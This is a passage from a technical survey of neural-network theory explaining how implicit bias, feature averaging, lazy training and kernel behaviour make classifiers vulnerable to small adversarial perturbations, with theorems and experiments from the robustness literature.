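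For the end of training, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, which applies to any fully connected layer. Let such a layer turn activations $h_a$ into $h_b = W h_a$, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be minus the gradients of the loss with respect to them. The hypothesis states that, after training,

$$\mathbb{E}[h_a h_a^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[g_a g_a^\top] \propto W^\top W, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h_b h_b^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[g_b g_b^\top] \propto W W^\top.$$

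Each side of the layer has three pairs of matrices, which gives six relations. Together, these relations mean that activations vary only along directions that affect the loss. The relation between $W^\top W$ and the gradients is close to the Neural Feature Ansatz, but uses gradients of the loss rather than of the output.

Noise in the gradients spreads the activations out, weight decay shrinks them, and the two effects have to balance by the end of training. This explanation differs from the one for early alignment. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all six relations held well in the last two layers, with correlations above 0.7 from quite early in training. In fully connected networks, more weight decay always made the relations hold better.

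The evidence is weaker for other layers. In a six-layer transformer trained on web text, activations and gradients shared much of their structure, but their eigenvalues were proportional only from the third layer on. The activation eigenvalues grew as the cube of the gradient eigenvalues in the first layer and as the square in the second. Convolutional layers aligned less well than fully connected ones. Ziyin and colleagues thus provide evidence that large networks end up with aligned representations, but not that this happens because neurons turn early in training, while their weights are small.

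### Alignment and generalisation

The alignment equation holds even for random labels, as does the Features at Convergence Theorem, and Boursier and Flammarion's theorem also allows them. Alignment alone therefore cannot explain why networks generalise on real labels.

This early turning can explain why a wide network often behaves like a narrow one. If a few label-weighted sums point along directions that matter for the task, as they do for the W-shaped line and the XOR clusters, the network learns a simple function that also works on new data. Whether they do depends on the data, so Maennel and colleagues left open whether their finite list of functions approximates smooth targets well.

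Responding to the right cluster isn't enough either. Frei and colleagues give the example of a network whose positive neurons point along $\mu_1 + 100\mu_2$ and its opposite, while the negative neurons point along $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$. Each positive neuron is on for one of the clusters at $\pm\mu_1$ and off for the other, as it should be. But the network computes

$$|(\mu_1 + 100\mu_2) \cdot x| - |\mu_2 \cdot x|,$$

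which equals 99 at $x = \mu_2$, where the correct label is $-1$.

A network may be fragile even when its neurons point in directions that give correct predictions. The neuron at 45 degrees responds correctly to both $e_1$ and $e_2$, but it combines them into a single feature. Li, Pan and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this kind of feature averaging.

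## The case that averaged directions make networks fragile

Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to find some of them rather than others. Theorists call this implicit bias. They usually study it to explain why networks generalise, but since 2022 several have argued that it also makes networks fragile. For one simple type of data, they proved that gradient descent finds networks that classify new inputs almost perfectly but fail under small perturbations, even though much more robust networks exist.

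### Clusters at right angles

The data form $K$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and each input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise. The first $K_1$ clusters make up the positive class and the other $K_2 = K - K_1$ the negative class. The training labels give only the class, not the cluster. Telling even digits from odd ones is roughly this kind of task, with five digits in each class.

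The clusters remain easy to tell apart even though the noise can be as long as the centres, because in $d$ dimensions, noise of length one has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any fixed direction.

Two centres from different classes that are at right angles lie $\sqrt 2$ apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations longer than half that distance, about 0.71, around both. If much smaller perturbations fool a trained network, the distance between the classes does not explain why.

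### Why the class averages predict well

The averaged classifier has only two neurons:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \le K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k > K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\Big).$$

One weight vector points along the average of the positive centres and the other along the average of the negative ones. An input equal to $\mu_1$ has an inner product of 1 with $\mu_1$ and 0 with all the other centres, so the positive neuron outputs 1, the negative neuron outputs 0, and $F = 1$. The same holds at every positive centre, and $F = -1$ at every negative one.

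Noise with the same norm as the cluster centres changes the difference between the two sums by about $\sqrt{K/d}$. With 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions this is 0.1, so an error would need noise ten standard deviations from its mean. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proved that the probability of an error falls exponentially as $d/K$ grows. A network can therefore have almost perfect clean accuracy without distinguishing the clusters within each class.

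### The attack on the averages

An attacker can push against all the averaged features at once. Starting from $\mu_1$, take

$$x' = \mu_1 - \frac{r}{\sqrt K}\Big(\sum_{k \le K_1} \mu_k - \sum_{k > K_1} \mu_k\Big).$$

The vector in brackets has length $\sqrt K$, so the perturbation has length $r$. It lowers the positive neuron's input by $rK_1/\sqrt K$ and raises the negative neuron's input by $rK_2/\sqrt K$. The output falls from 1 to

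$$F(x') = 1 - \frac{r(K_1 + K_2)}{\sqrt K} = 1 - r\sqrt K,$$

which reaches zero at $r = 1/\sqrt K$.

With ten clusters, five in each class, this radius is 0.32. The attack changes the input's component along each centre by only 0.1. The input still has a component of 0.9 along its own centre and at most 0.1 along any other, so it still belongs to the same cluster. But the positive neuron's sum is now $0.9 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the negative neuron's is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Making the attack slightly longer changes the predicted class. Random noise of the same length in 1,000 dimensions would typically change the output by about 0.03.

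Giving each cluster its own neuron does not help much by itself. If the neurons are plain ReLUs without biases, each negative neuron responds to even a slight increase in the input's component along its centre. The attacker can therefore lower the component along $\mu_1$ and raise the components along all the negative centres. This takes a perturbation of length $1/\sqrt{K_2 + 1}$, which is not much longer than before.

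A robust classifier needs neurons that ignore small components, and a negative bias makes them do so. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\mu_k \cdot x - 1)$ is off unless the component along $\mu_k$ exceeds one half, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can switch on a neuron for the wrong cluster. Squaring each neuron's output also works, because it turns a response of 0.1 into 0.01. Min and Vidal proved that a classifier with squared outputs, or higher powers, withstands perturbations up to about 0.71. For two classes with equal numbers of clusters and little noise, the robust radii are as follows.

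| Number of clusters | Averaged classifier | One plain ReLU per cluster | One squared ReLU per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Some papers use centres of length $\sqrt d$, which multiplies every radius by $\sqrt d$. The averaged classifier then has a robust radius of $\sqrt{d/K}$, while the best possible radius is proportional to $\sqrt d$. For 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the centres have length 55, the averaged classifier's radius is about 18, and the best possible radius is about 39.

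### Why small weights can mean fragile networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, gave the first proof that training leads to such fragile solutions. Their training data are single points, nearly at right angles to each other, instead of clusters. They build on an earlier theorem about networks trained with a logistic or exponential loss and very small gradient steps. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly with a low enough loss, its weights $\theta$ keep growing, and their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

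$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i; \theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is called margin maximisation. Training in effect minimises the size of the weights while keeping the output for every training point at least 1 on the correct side, although a stationary point may not be the best solution.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also give the largest distance between the training points and the decision boundary. Vardi and colleagues show with a simple example that this fails for networks. Let the $d$ training points $x_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and lie along the coordinate axes, half of them in each class. Compare two networks that have one neuron per training point, of the form

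$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{2}{d}\, x_j \cdot x - 1\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{1}{d}\, x_j \cdot x\big).$$

Both networks output exactly 1 or $-1$ on each training point. The network without biases has hidden weights half as long, so margin maximisation favours it. But a perturbation of length 2.8 can change its output from 1 to $-1$, however large $d$ is. The network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$, which is 50 when $d = 10{,}000$.

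Averaging reduces the total weight even more. A neuron with output weight $v$ and hidden weights $w$ adds $\tfrac12(v^2 + \|w\|^2)$ to the quantity that margin maximisation minimises. Its output depends only on the product of the two layers, so rescaling them can lower this amount to a minimum of $|v|\,\|w\|$ without changing the output. For ten clusters with centres of length one, ten separate neurons without biases add 10 in total, whereas the two neurons of the averaged classifier add $2\sqrt5$, or about 4.5. For 100 clusters, the totals are 100 and about 14. Minimising the weights therefore favours the classifier with the smallest robust radius in the table.

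Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point is fragile if the number $m$ of training points is small enough relative to the dimension $d$ and each class has a fixed share of the points. An attacker can change the predicted class of every training point with a single perturbation along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, by subtracting it from positive points and adding it to negative ones. The result holds for networks of any width.

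The experiments used networks trained on random points with random labels in up to 1,000 dimensions. The theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$ such points, but the attack also worked with $d^{1.5}$ points, which is more than 31,000 in the largest case. A perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the predicted class of every point whose output was within about 10% of the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to generalise, and the theorem is also only about training points.

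### One property behind both results

Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the argument to clustered data and new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They proved that every stationary point of the margin problem generalises well but is fragile. The result requires at least $K \ln^2 d$ training examples for $K$ clusters in $d$ dimensions (about 645 for 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions), which makes it very likely that every cluster is represented.

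At a stationary point, each hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training points that activate the neuron. Frei and colleagues showed that the positive neurons together have components of similar size along all the positive centres, as do the negative neurons along all the negative centres. The network therefore gives a new input from any cluster a large output of the correct sign, but the same components make it sensitive to changes along all $K$ centres at once. In the units of the table, the output is of order one while its gradient is of order $\sqrt K$, so a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt K$ is enough to change the output's sign.

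The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their classes. Apart from its sign, it is the same for almost all inputs and for every two-layer network that training could converge to. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, even when the networks were trained on different images. The result matches experiments only loosely, though, because Szegedy and colleagues tailored each perturbation to one image and one network.

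Frei and colleagues also compare these networks with a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point. If the clusters are tight, this classifier is just as accurate on new inputs, but changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order one in the same units. An accurate classifier for these data therefore need not be fragile.

For ten clusters with centres at exact right angles and noise as long as the centres, the theorem's condition on noise and overlap requires about 50 million dimensions. If the noise is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt d$, about 3,400 dimensions are enough. Such conditions are often stricter than the effect requires, but the theorem still does not apply directly to noisy clusters at the scale of ordinary image data.

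### The feature-averaging theorem

The results on margin maximisation do not determine what the trained network looks like. Min and Vidal conjectured that a wide ReLU network trained from small initial weights ends up close to a multiple of the averaged classifier $F$ if the clusters are tight and the training set is large.

The alignment equation suggests why training favours the averaged direction. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the positive average if all the positive centres and none of the negative ones activate it. It then grows exponentially at a rate of $\sqrt{K_1}$, compared with 1 for a neuron aligned with a single centre. With five positive clusters ($K_1 = 5$), the rate is about 2.2, so the averaged neuron soon dominates the output.

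Min and Vidal tested the conjecture on a network of 2,000 neurons, using 1,000-dimensional data in ten clusters, six of them positive. The initial weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. After training, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along one of the two class averages. The network as a whole was close to $F$, though its distance from $F$ increased slightly with more noise.

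At ICLR 2025, Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for ReLU networks in a slightly different setting. They fix the output weights, half of them positive and half negative, and train the hidden weights and biases by gradient descent with a logistic loss. The noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, so a random neuron is initially active on some of the points in almost every cluster. The first gradient step therefore pulls each positive neuron towards all the positive centres and pushes it away from the negative ones. After this step, every positive training point activates every positive neuron. If each cluster were instead a single point, with no noise and all points exactly orthogonal, different neurons could align with different subsets of the points.

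If the network's output were lower on one positive cluster than on the others, the loss would be steeper there and the neurons would move towards that cluster's centre faster. The components along all the positive centres therefore stay nearly equal, and Li and colleagues show that they grow roughly as the logarithm of the training time. The positive neurons become inactive on negative points, which then stop affecting them, so the components along negative centres stay close to zero.

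In feature averaging, each neuron points along the average of many cluster centres rather than a single one. Li and colleagues proved that when this happens with $K$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$, clean accuracy tends to 1 while robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ tends to 0. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases withstands perturbations of radius $\sqrt d/3$. Their assumptions include a dimension of at least order $K^{10}$ and at least order $K^7$ training examples. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements may not be the tightest possible.

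### Tests on synthetic data and images

In practice, averaging appears at a much smaller scale. Li and colleagues trained ten neurons on 1,000 examples from ten clusters, five in each class, in 3,072 dimensions. The initial weights were about $10^{-5}$. After 100 steps, each neuron's weight vector had nearly equal cosines with the five centres of its own class and much lower cosines with the other five. A perfect average of five orthogonal centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, about 0.45, with each of them.

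They then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values tested | Li and colleagues' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 to 50,000 | More data does not prevent averaging |
| Ratio of signal to noise | 0.5 to 2 | Averaging occurs throughout |
| Shortest and longest centre, relative to the mean | 1.0 and 1.0, to 0.6 and 1.4 | Equal lengths are not necessary |
| Cosine between centres | 0.00001 to 0.009 | Exact right angles are not necessary |
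| Initial weights | 0.00001 to 0.001 | Averaging needs small initial weights |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Averaging needs a small learning rate |

The theory fits the finding that more data does not help. The averaged classifier already predicts almost perfectly, so extra examples with the same labels provide no training signal to change it.

Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, the first five and the last five. They took a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons, and trained only the new layers to distinguish the two groups. As cluster centres, they used the average activations for each original class, measured just before the new layers. Again, the neurons had similar cosines with all five centres in their own group. They found the same pattern with image representations from CLIP,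 a model trained on images and their captions.

These results support the theory less than they seem to, because the pretrained ResNet had already learned to separate the ten classes, so its activations were clustered before they reached the new layers. The experiment shows that a small network averages clusters already present in its input, but not whether a network trained from scratch on two groups of photographs forms ten clusters and then averages them.

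Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell odd from even MNIST digits was less robust than one trained on all ten digit labels. They found the same difference between training on two groups of CIFAR-10 classes and training on the individual classes. The theory predicts this result, but they did not check whether the networks' neurons pointed along averages, so other effects of the extra labels could also explain it.

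### What the argument owes to right angles

The averages are fragile because the clusters in a class share no common direction. Suppose instead that centres in the same class have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, while centres in opposite classes are still at right angles. With 100 clusters, 50 in each class, an input at one centre now gives its own class's neuron $1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$ instead of 1. The vector the attack pushes along grows only about fivefold, from 10 to 50.5, so the robust radius rises from 0.10 to $25.5/50.5$, or 0.50, not far below the maximum of 0.71. If the members of a class share a strong common direction, their average is a fairly robust feature.

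The theorems and tests cover only much smaller overlaps. Frei and colleagues allow cosines up to about $1/(10K)$, which is 0.01 for 10 clusters and 0.001 for 100, and the largest cosine that Li and colleagues tested on synthetic data was 0.009. Photographs of different dog breeds presumably overlap more than that. Even for digits, Min and Vidal had to subtract the average image to bring the correlations between different digits close to zero or below, and they acknowledge that MNIST does not satisfy their assumptions.

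In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether inputs must be exactly orthogonal in a related problem, regression with a squared loss. When they are, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, but for some other datasets no such description exists. They proved that with random high-dimensional inputs, gradient descent finds a solution close to the smallest-norm one. If the inputs have unit variance in every direction, the gap is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.1 for 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. Approximate orthogonality can therefore be enough for results of this kind, but this one needs far more dimensions than examples and does not address robustness.

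The cluster model also makes classification easy, because under Frei and colleagues' assumptions a linear classifier with direction $\sum_{k \le K_1} \mu_k - \sum_{k > K_1} \mu_k$ separates the two classes. They conjecture that their results extend to many more clusters, where no linear classifier works. In the XOR data from *Random Feature Amplification*, each class has two opposite centres whose average is zero, so no averaged classifier can solve the task. The neurons learn individual centres instead.

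### Is the feature-learning regime to blame?

Li and colleagues found that averaging requires small initial weights, which also put a network in the feature-learning regime. Frei and colleagues' theorem, however, does not depend on the initial weights. A network that starts with large weights, and at first trains lazily, also becomes fragile on these data if its average loss ever falls below $1/n$ and training continues for long enough. The need for small initial weights therefore does not show that feature learning causes the fragility or that larger initial weights would prevent it.

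This does not prove that lazy networks are fragile. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, in which the weights grow without bound and the network leaves the lazy regime wherever it started. Frei and colleagues place their result in the feature-learning regime. Convergence can also be very slow, because the distance to the limit may shrink only as $1/\log t$. At that rate, a network that has trained for 1,000 steps must reach a million to halve the distance. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about a network that starts with large weights and stops soon after fitting its data. Li and colleagues' result for small weights does apply after a finite number of steps.

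A network can also be fragile without feature averaging. In Vardi and colleagues' example without biases, each neuron points along a single training point, yet a short perturbation changes the network's classification. Here, as with feature averaging, small changes along many directions add up in the output because no threshold filters them out. For data of this type, the preference for small weights therefore explains fragility more generally than averaging does, since it favours both combining the centres and dropping the biases that would protect separate neurons.

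## The case that networks are fragile without learning features

Several theorists have proved that tiny perturbations change the output of networks with random weights, and later results extend this to networks trained in the lazy regime. An untrained network has no learned features that could make it fragile, so feature learning can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

### Why one gradient step flips a random network

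A linear function $w \cdot x$ with random weights is already fragile when the input has many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, $w$ is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the input's component along $w$, which is its distance from the decision boundary, is only about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For an image with 784 pixels, a perturbation 1/28 as long as the image is typically enough to change the output's sign.

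A random network behaves in nearly the same way. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studied the two-layer network from the first section with its output multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$. Each $v_j$ is randomly 1 or $-1$, the $w_j$ are Gaussian vectors of length about 1, and the inputs have length $\sqrt d$. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output typically has magnitude about 0.7. The gradient with respect to $x$ also has length about 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 1 against it would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer step would change the sign.

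The gradient stays nearly the same because a step of length 1 changes $w_j \cdot x$ by only about $1/\sqrt d$, while $w_j \cdot x$ is of order one. With $d = 784$, only about 1% of the neurons switch on or off. The successful step is short compared with the input, which has length 28.

Bubeck and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with between about $d \log^2 d$ and about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ neurons. For smooth activation functions, they need no such lower limit. They note that, for ReLU networks, a step along $\sum_j v_j w_j$ would work as well as one along the gradient. That direction doesn't depend on the input, so an attacker can use it on any image.

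The one-step result extends *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), which covers random networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Such a layer maps many dimensions to few, so any small change in its output can be produced by some small change in its input. The same holds for several such layers in sequence, so the gradient does not become small anywhere near the input. Following the gradient in small steps then flips the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) treats other activation functions.

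Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists, so the fragility of these networks comes from their weights and not from the data. But an untrained network is no more accurate than chance, so it has no reliably correct predictions for a perturbation to change. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to length 28. A perturbation of a few units, about the size their theory predicts, changed the networks' predictions on most images. However, these networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the experiment can't show how much of the fragility was left over from the random weights and how much was created by training.

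### No robust network near its random starting point

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) closed part of this gap. It uses the same two-layer network but a different scale, with inputs of length 1 and initial hidden weight vectors of length about $\sqrt d$. The output weights stay fixed. A network counts as lazy if every hidden weight vector ends up within $C/\sqrt m$ of its initial value, for some constant $C$.

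Their theorem shows that for any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, a single gradient step whose length is of order $1/\sqrt d$ changes the predicted class in every lazy network at once. This holds however the network was trained, so even adversarial training, which uses perturbed images as training examples, cannot help if the weights stay this close to where they started. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the robust error (one minus the robust accuracy) is at least 90% at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

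The proof compares what training does to the output with what it does to the gradient. Moving each of $m$ weight vectors by $C/\sqrt m$ changes the output by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} \cdot m \cdot \frac{C}{\sqrt m} = C,$$

which is enough to fit labels of 1 and $-1$. The gradient starts with a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 20 for MNIST. The movement of the weights changes it by at most $C$, plus a contribution from neurons that switch on or off, and only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons can do so. In high dimensions, the gradient therefore remains of order $\sqrt d$ while the output remains of order one. Lazy training adds a useful classifier to a steep random function, but the random function is as steep as before.

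The result extends to a cone of weights. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the output, so scaling a lazy network's hidden weights in this way leaves it equally fragile. The theorem can therefore cover a network whose weights are very far from their starting point, as long as they have mainly grown in size rather than changed direction.

The theorem requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. Ignoring constants, no width falls in this range until $d$ reaches about 3 million. In practice, the effect appears at much smaller $d$. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector left the lazy region. Test error was below 1%, and the shortest successful gradient step, relative to the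 length of the image, shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

They then used adversarial training with a hard limit on how far each weight vector could move. At a width of 1,000 and a limit of 0.32, robust accuracy fell to zero for perturbations slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size images. In a second test they fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and relaxed the limit, and the networks withstood every attack once the limit exceeded about $25/\sqrt m$. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) goes further, reading their theorem to imply that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general.

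I am cautious about that reading. At a width of 1,000, the limit of $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, which is less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length of 28.

 

A network can therefore pass this test with hidden weights that have hardly moved. A simpler explanation is that a perturbation of 0.2 changes the output by about 4 when the gradient has length 20, so a network can resist it only if the limit on the weights allows outputs well above 4. The experiment suggests that training has to outweigh the random function, which is a weaker requirement than learning new features.

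The proof also depends on the random function, which Chizat and colleagues' paired neurons cancel, together with its gradient, before training starts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with paired neurons. Wang and colleagues discuss a related conflict with an earlier theorem by Gao and colleagues, who showed that adversarial training can reach a low robust training loss near the initial weights. That theorem assumes that a robust classifier exists near those weights, and Wang and colleagues reply that this assumption may be false.

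### Adversarial examples from the kernel alone

Kernel regression with the NTK contains no random initial function, so it offers a cleaner test of fixed features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, worked out how to attack it. The prediction is a sum of similarities to the training inputs with weights $a_i$, so its gradient is

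$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \sum_i a_i \nabla_x K(x, x_i).$$

Each term of the gradient points in the direction that makes $x$ more similar to one training example. If the perturbation may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the best single step is

$$x' = x - \epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label of $x$. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can compute this before anyone has trained the network.

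Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 neurons and a small learning rate, which keeps them close to the lazy regime. They used MNIST and the task of telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the networks'. The kernel's adversarial examples reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and both eventually reduced it to zero. On CIFAR-10 the change per pixel was 8/255, which gives the whole perturbation a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

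The comparison subtracts each network's initial output, so the steep random function in Wang and colleagues' proof is unlikely to cause the fragility. A predictor with fixed features can be fragile because of how it fits the data.

This could also explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Networks that started from different random weights had gradients close to the same kernel gradient, so a perturbation that fools one should fool the others. The evidence covers wide two-layer networks with the same architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that networks of different depths may have similar enough kernels for the explanation to apply to them too, but they did not test this.

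### Robust and non-robust parts of a kernel prediction

Tsilivis and Kempe then split the prediction into parts, one for each eigenvector $q_i$ of the similarity table $\mathbf{K}$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \frac{q_i \cdot y}{\lambda_i}\; q_i \cdot k(x),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. They call each $f_i$ a feature, so a feature here is a function and not a direction in input space. It is useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the most common class. It is robust if an attack aimed at it cannot bring its accuracy down to zero, which is a lenient standard.

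Across several fully connected and convolutional kernels, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some were recognisable, with one apparently responding to the main colour of the image and another to horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but failed under attack, and these looked like noise. The formula may explain why, because dividing by a small $\lambda_i$ magnifies slight differences in similarity, including those that an attacker creates.

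Gradient descent first fits the components of the target function with large kernel eigenvalues, so a lazy network fits the robust features early and then gains accuracy from less robust ones. This agrees with the view that data contain predictive but non-robust features, except that here the kernel determines which functions count as features.

Tsilivis and Kempe discarded the non-robust features and built kernels from only the most robust ones. On cars and aeroplanes this gave some robustness, with the best result at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, they found no selection that combined robustness with reasonable accuracy. This suggests that a fixed kernel has too few robust features to rely on alone, though it doesn't rule out building a robust classifier from the same kernel in some other way.

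### What adversarial training does to the kernel

If robust features are scarce, training has to create them. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the NTK of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 during adversarial and ordinary training. In both cases the kernel changed quickly at first and then more slowly. Under adversarial training it turned further from its initial state but settled within a few epochs (passes through the data). It also grew far less, and its 20 largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of its total size. If large eigenvalues are still associated with robust features, the network had come to rely more on robust features.

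Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 over 200 epochs. In both adversarial and ordinary training, the kernel hardly changed from one epoch to the next from epoch 10 until they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100. They compared successive epochs, so small changes could still have added up.

If the kernel settles early, a linear model might be able to take over the rest of the training. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by linearising the network at the start, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continuing adversarial training. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they linearised. In these experiments, letting the kernel change for a while improved robustness. This is evidence that feature learning is part of the remedy,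 but only when the training procedure optimises for robustness.

### One target in three regimes

None of these results compares fixed and learned features on the same problem. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, did so for Gaussian inputs, unlimited training data and a quadratic target,

$$f^*(x) = x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}(B).$$

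They let the number of neurons and the dimension grow in proportion, and measure fragility by the average squared slope of the model relative to that of the target:

$$S(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f^*(x)\|^2}.$$

A smaller $S$ means a more robust model. The target itself has $S = 1$ and a constant has $S = 0$.

The simplest case is a target that curves equally in every direction, with quadratic activation functions and random weights that favour no direction. The formulas give these values for this case, with test error measured as a fraction of the target's variance.

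| Neurons per dimension | Fully trained: error, $S$ | Tangent kernel: error, $S$ | Random features: error, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 |

Random features are the most robust by this measure, but they have the largest error. The two numbers in every cell add up to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that persists with unlimited data.

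Much of the trade-off follows from the choice of measure, however. For a centred quadratic function with matrix $M$, the variance is $2\|M\|_F^2$ and the average squared slope is $4\|M\|_F^2$, so $S$ is the fraction of the target's variance that the model has learned. If the target depends on a single direction, for example, random features learn none of it in the limit. The random-feature model then gives the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust ($S = 0$) but leaves an error of 1. A fully trained network needs only one neuron to learn the same target exactly, and it has $S = 1$.

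Comparing a fully trained network with its own starting point is more informative. With enough neurons, full training replaces the random initial function with the target. In this model, feature learning therefore makes the network more robust if the target is flatter than the random function, and less robust if it is steeper.

Dohmatob and Bietti also conclude that a large initialisation harms lazy networks. According to their theorem, the tangent-kernel model keeps the full slope of the initial function on top of its own, while its test error stays the same. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a leftover random function would increase the test error. Training to the optimum on unlimited data should also remove the initial function, since halving every hidden weight vector in the linearised model cancels it exactly.

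Their analysis of a network in which only the output weights are trained is easier to accept. The initial function does not affect the final network if training runs to the end, but it worsens both error and robustness if training stops early. A limited training set should have a similar effect to stopping early, because kernel regression corrects only the modes above its learning threshold and leaves the rest of the random function in place. This would explain why so much of the fragility in Wang and colleagues' networks comes from their initial weights.

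### The law of robustness

A network may also be fragile because it is too small. This claim is usually stated in terms of the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that causes it. If a network outputs exactly 1 or $-1$ on its training points, perturbing any of them by less than $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ cannot change its predicted class.

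Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2020 that any two-layer network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c \sqrt{n/m}$$

for some constant $c$, if the inputs are random points on a sphere or Gaussian with a length of about 1. With 50,000 examples, the square root is 10 for 500 neurons and 1 for 50,000. Far fewer neurons can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about one neuron per example.

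Bubeck and Sellke later proved a version for models with $p$ parameters, in which the bound is about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. For a network the size of Zhang and colleagues' Inception model, with 1.65 million parameters and trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the bound is about 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires bounded parameters, and the result is false for three-layer networks with unbounded weights.

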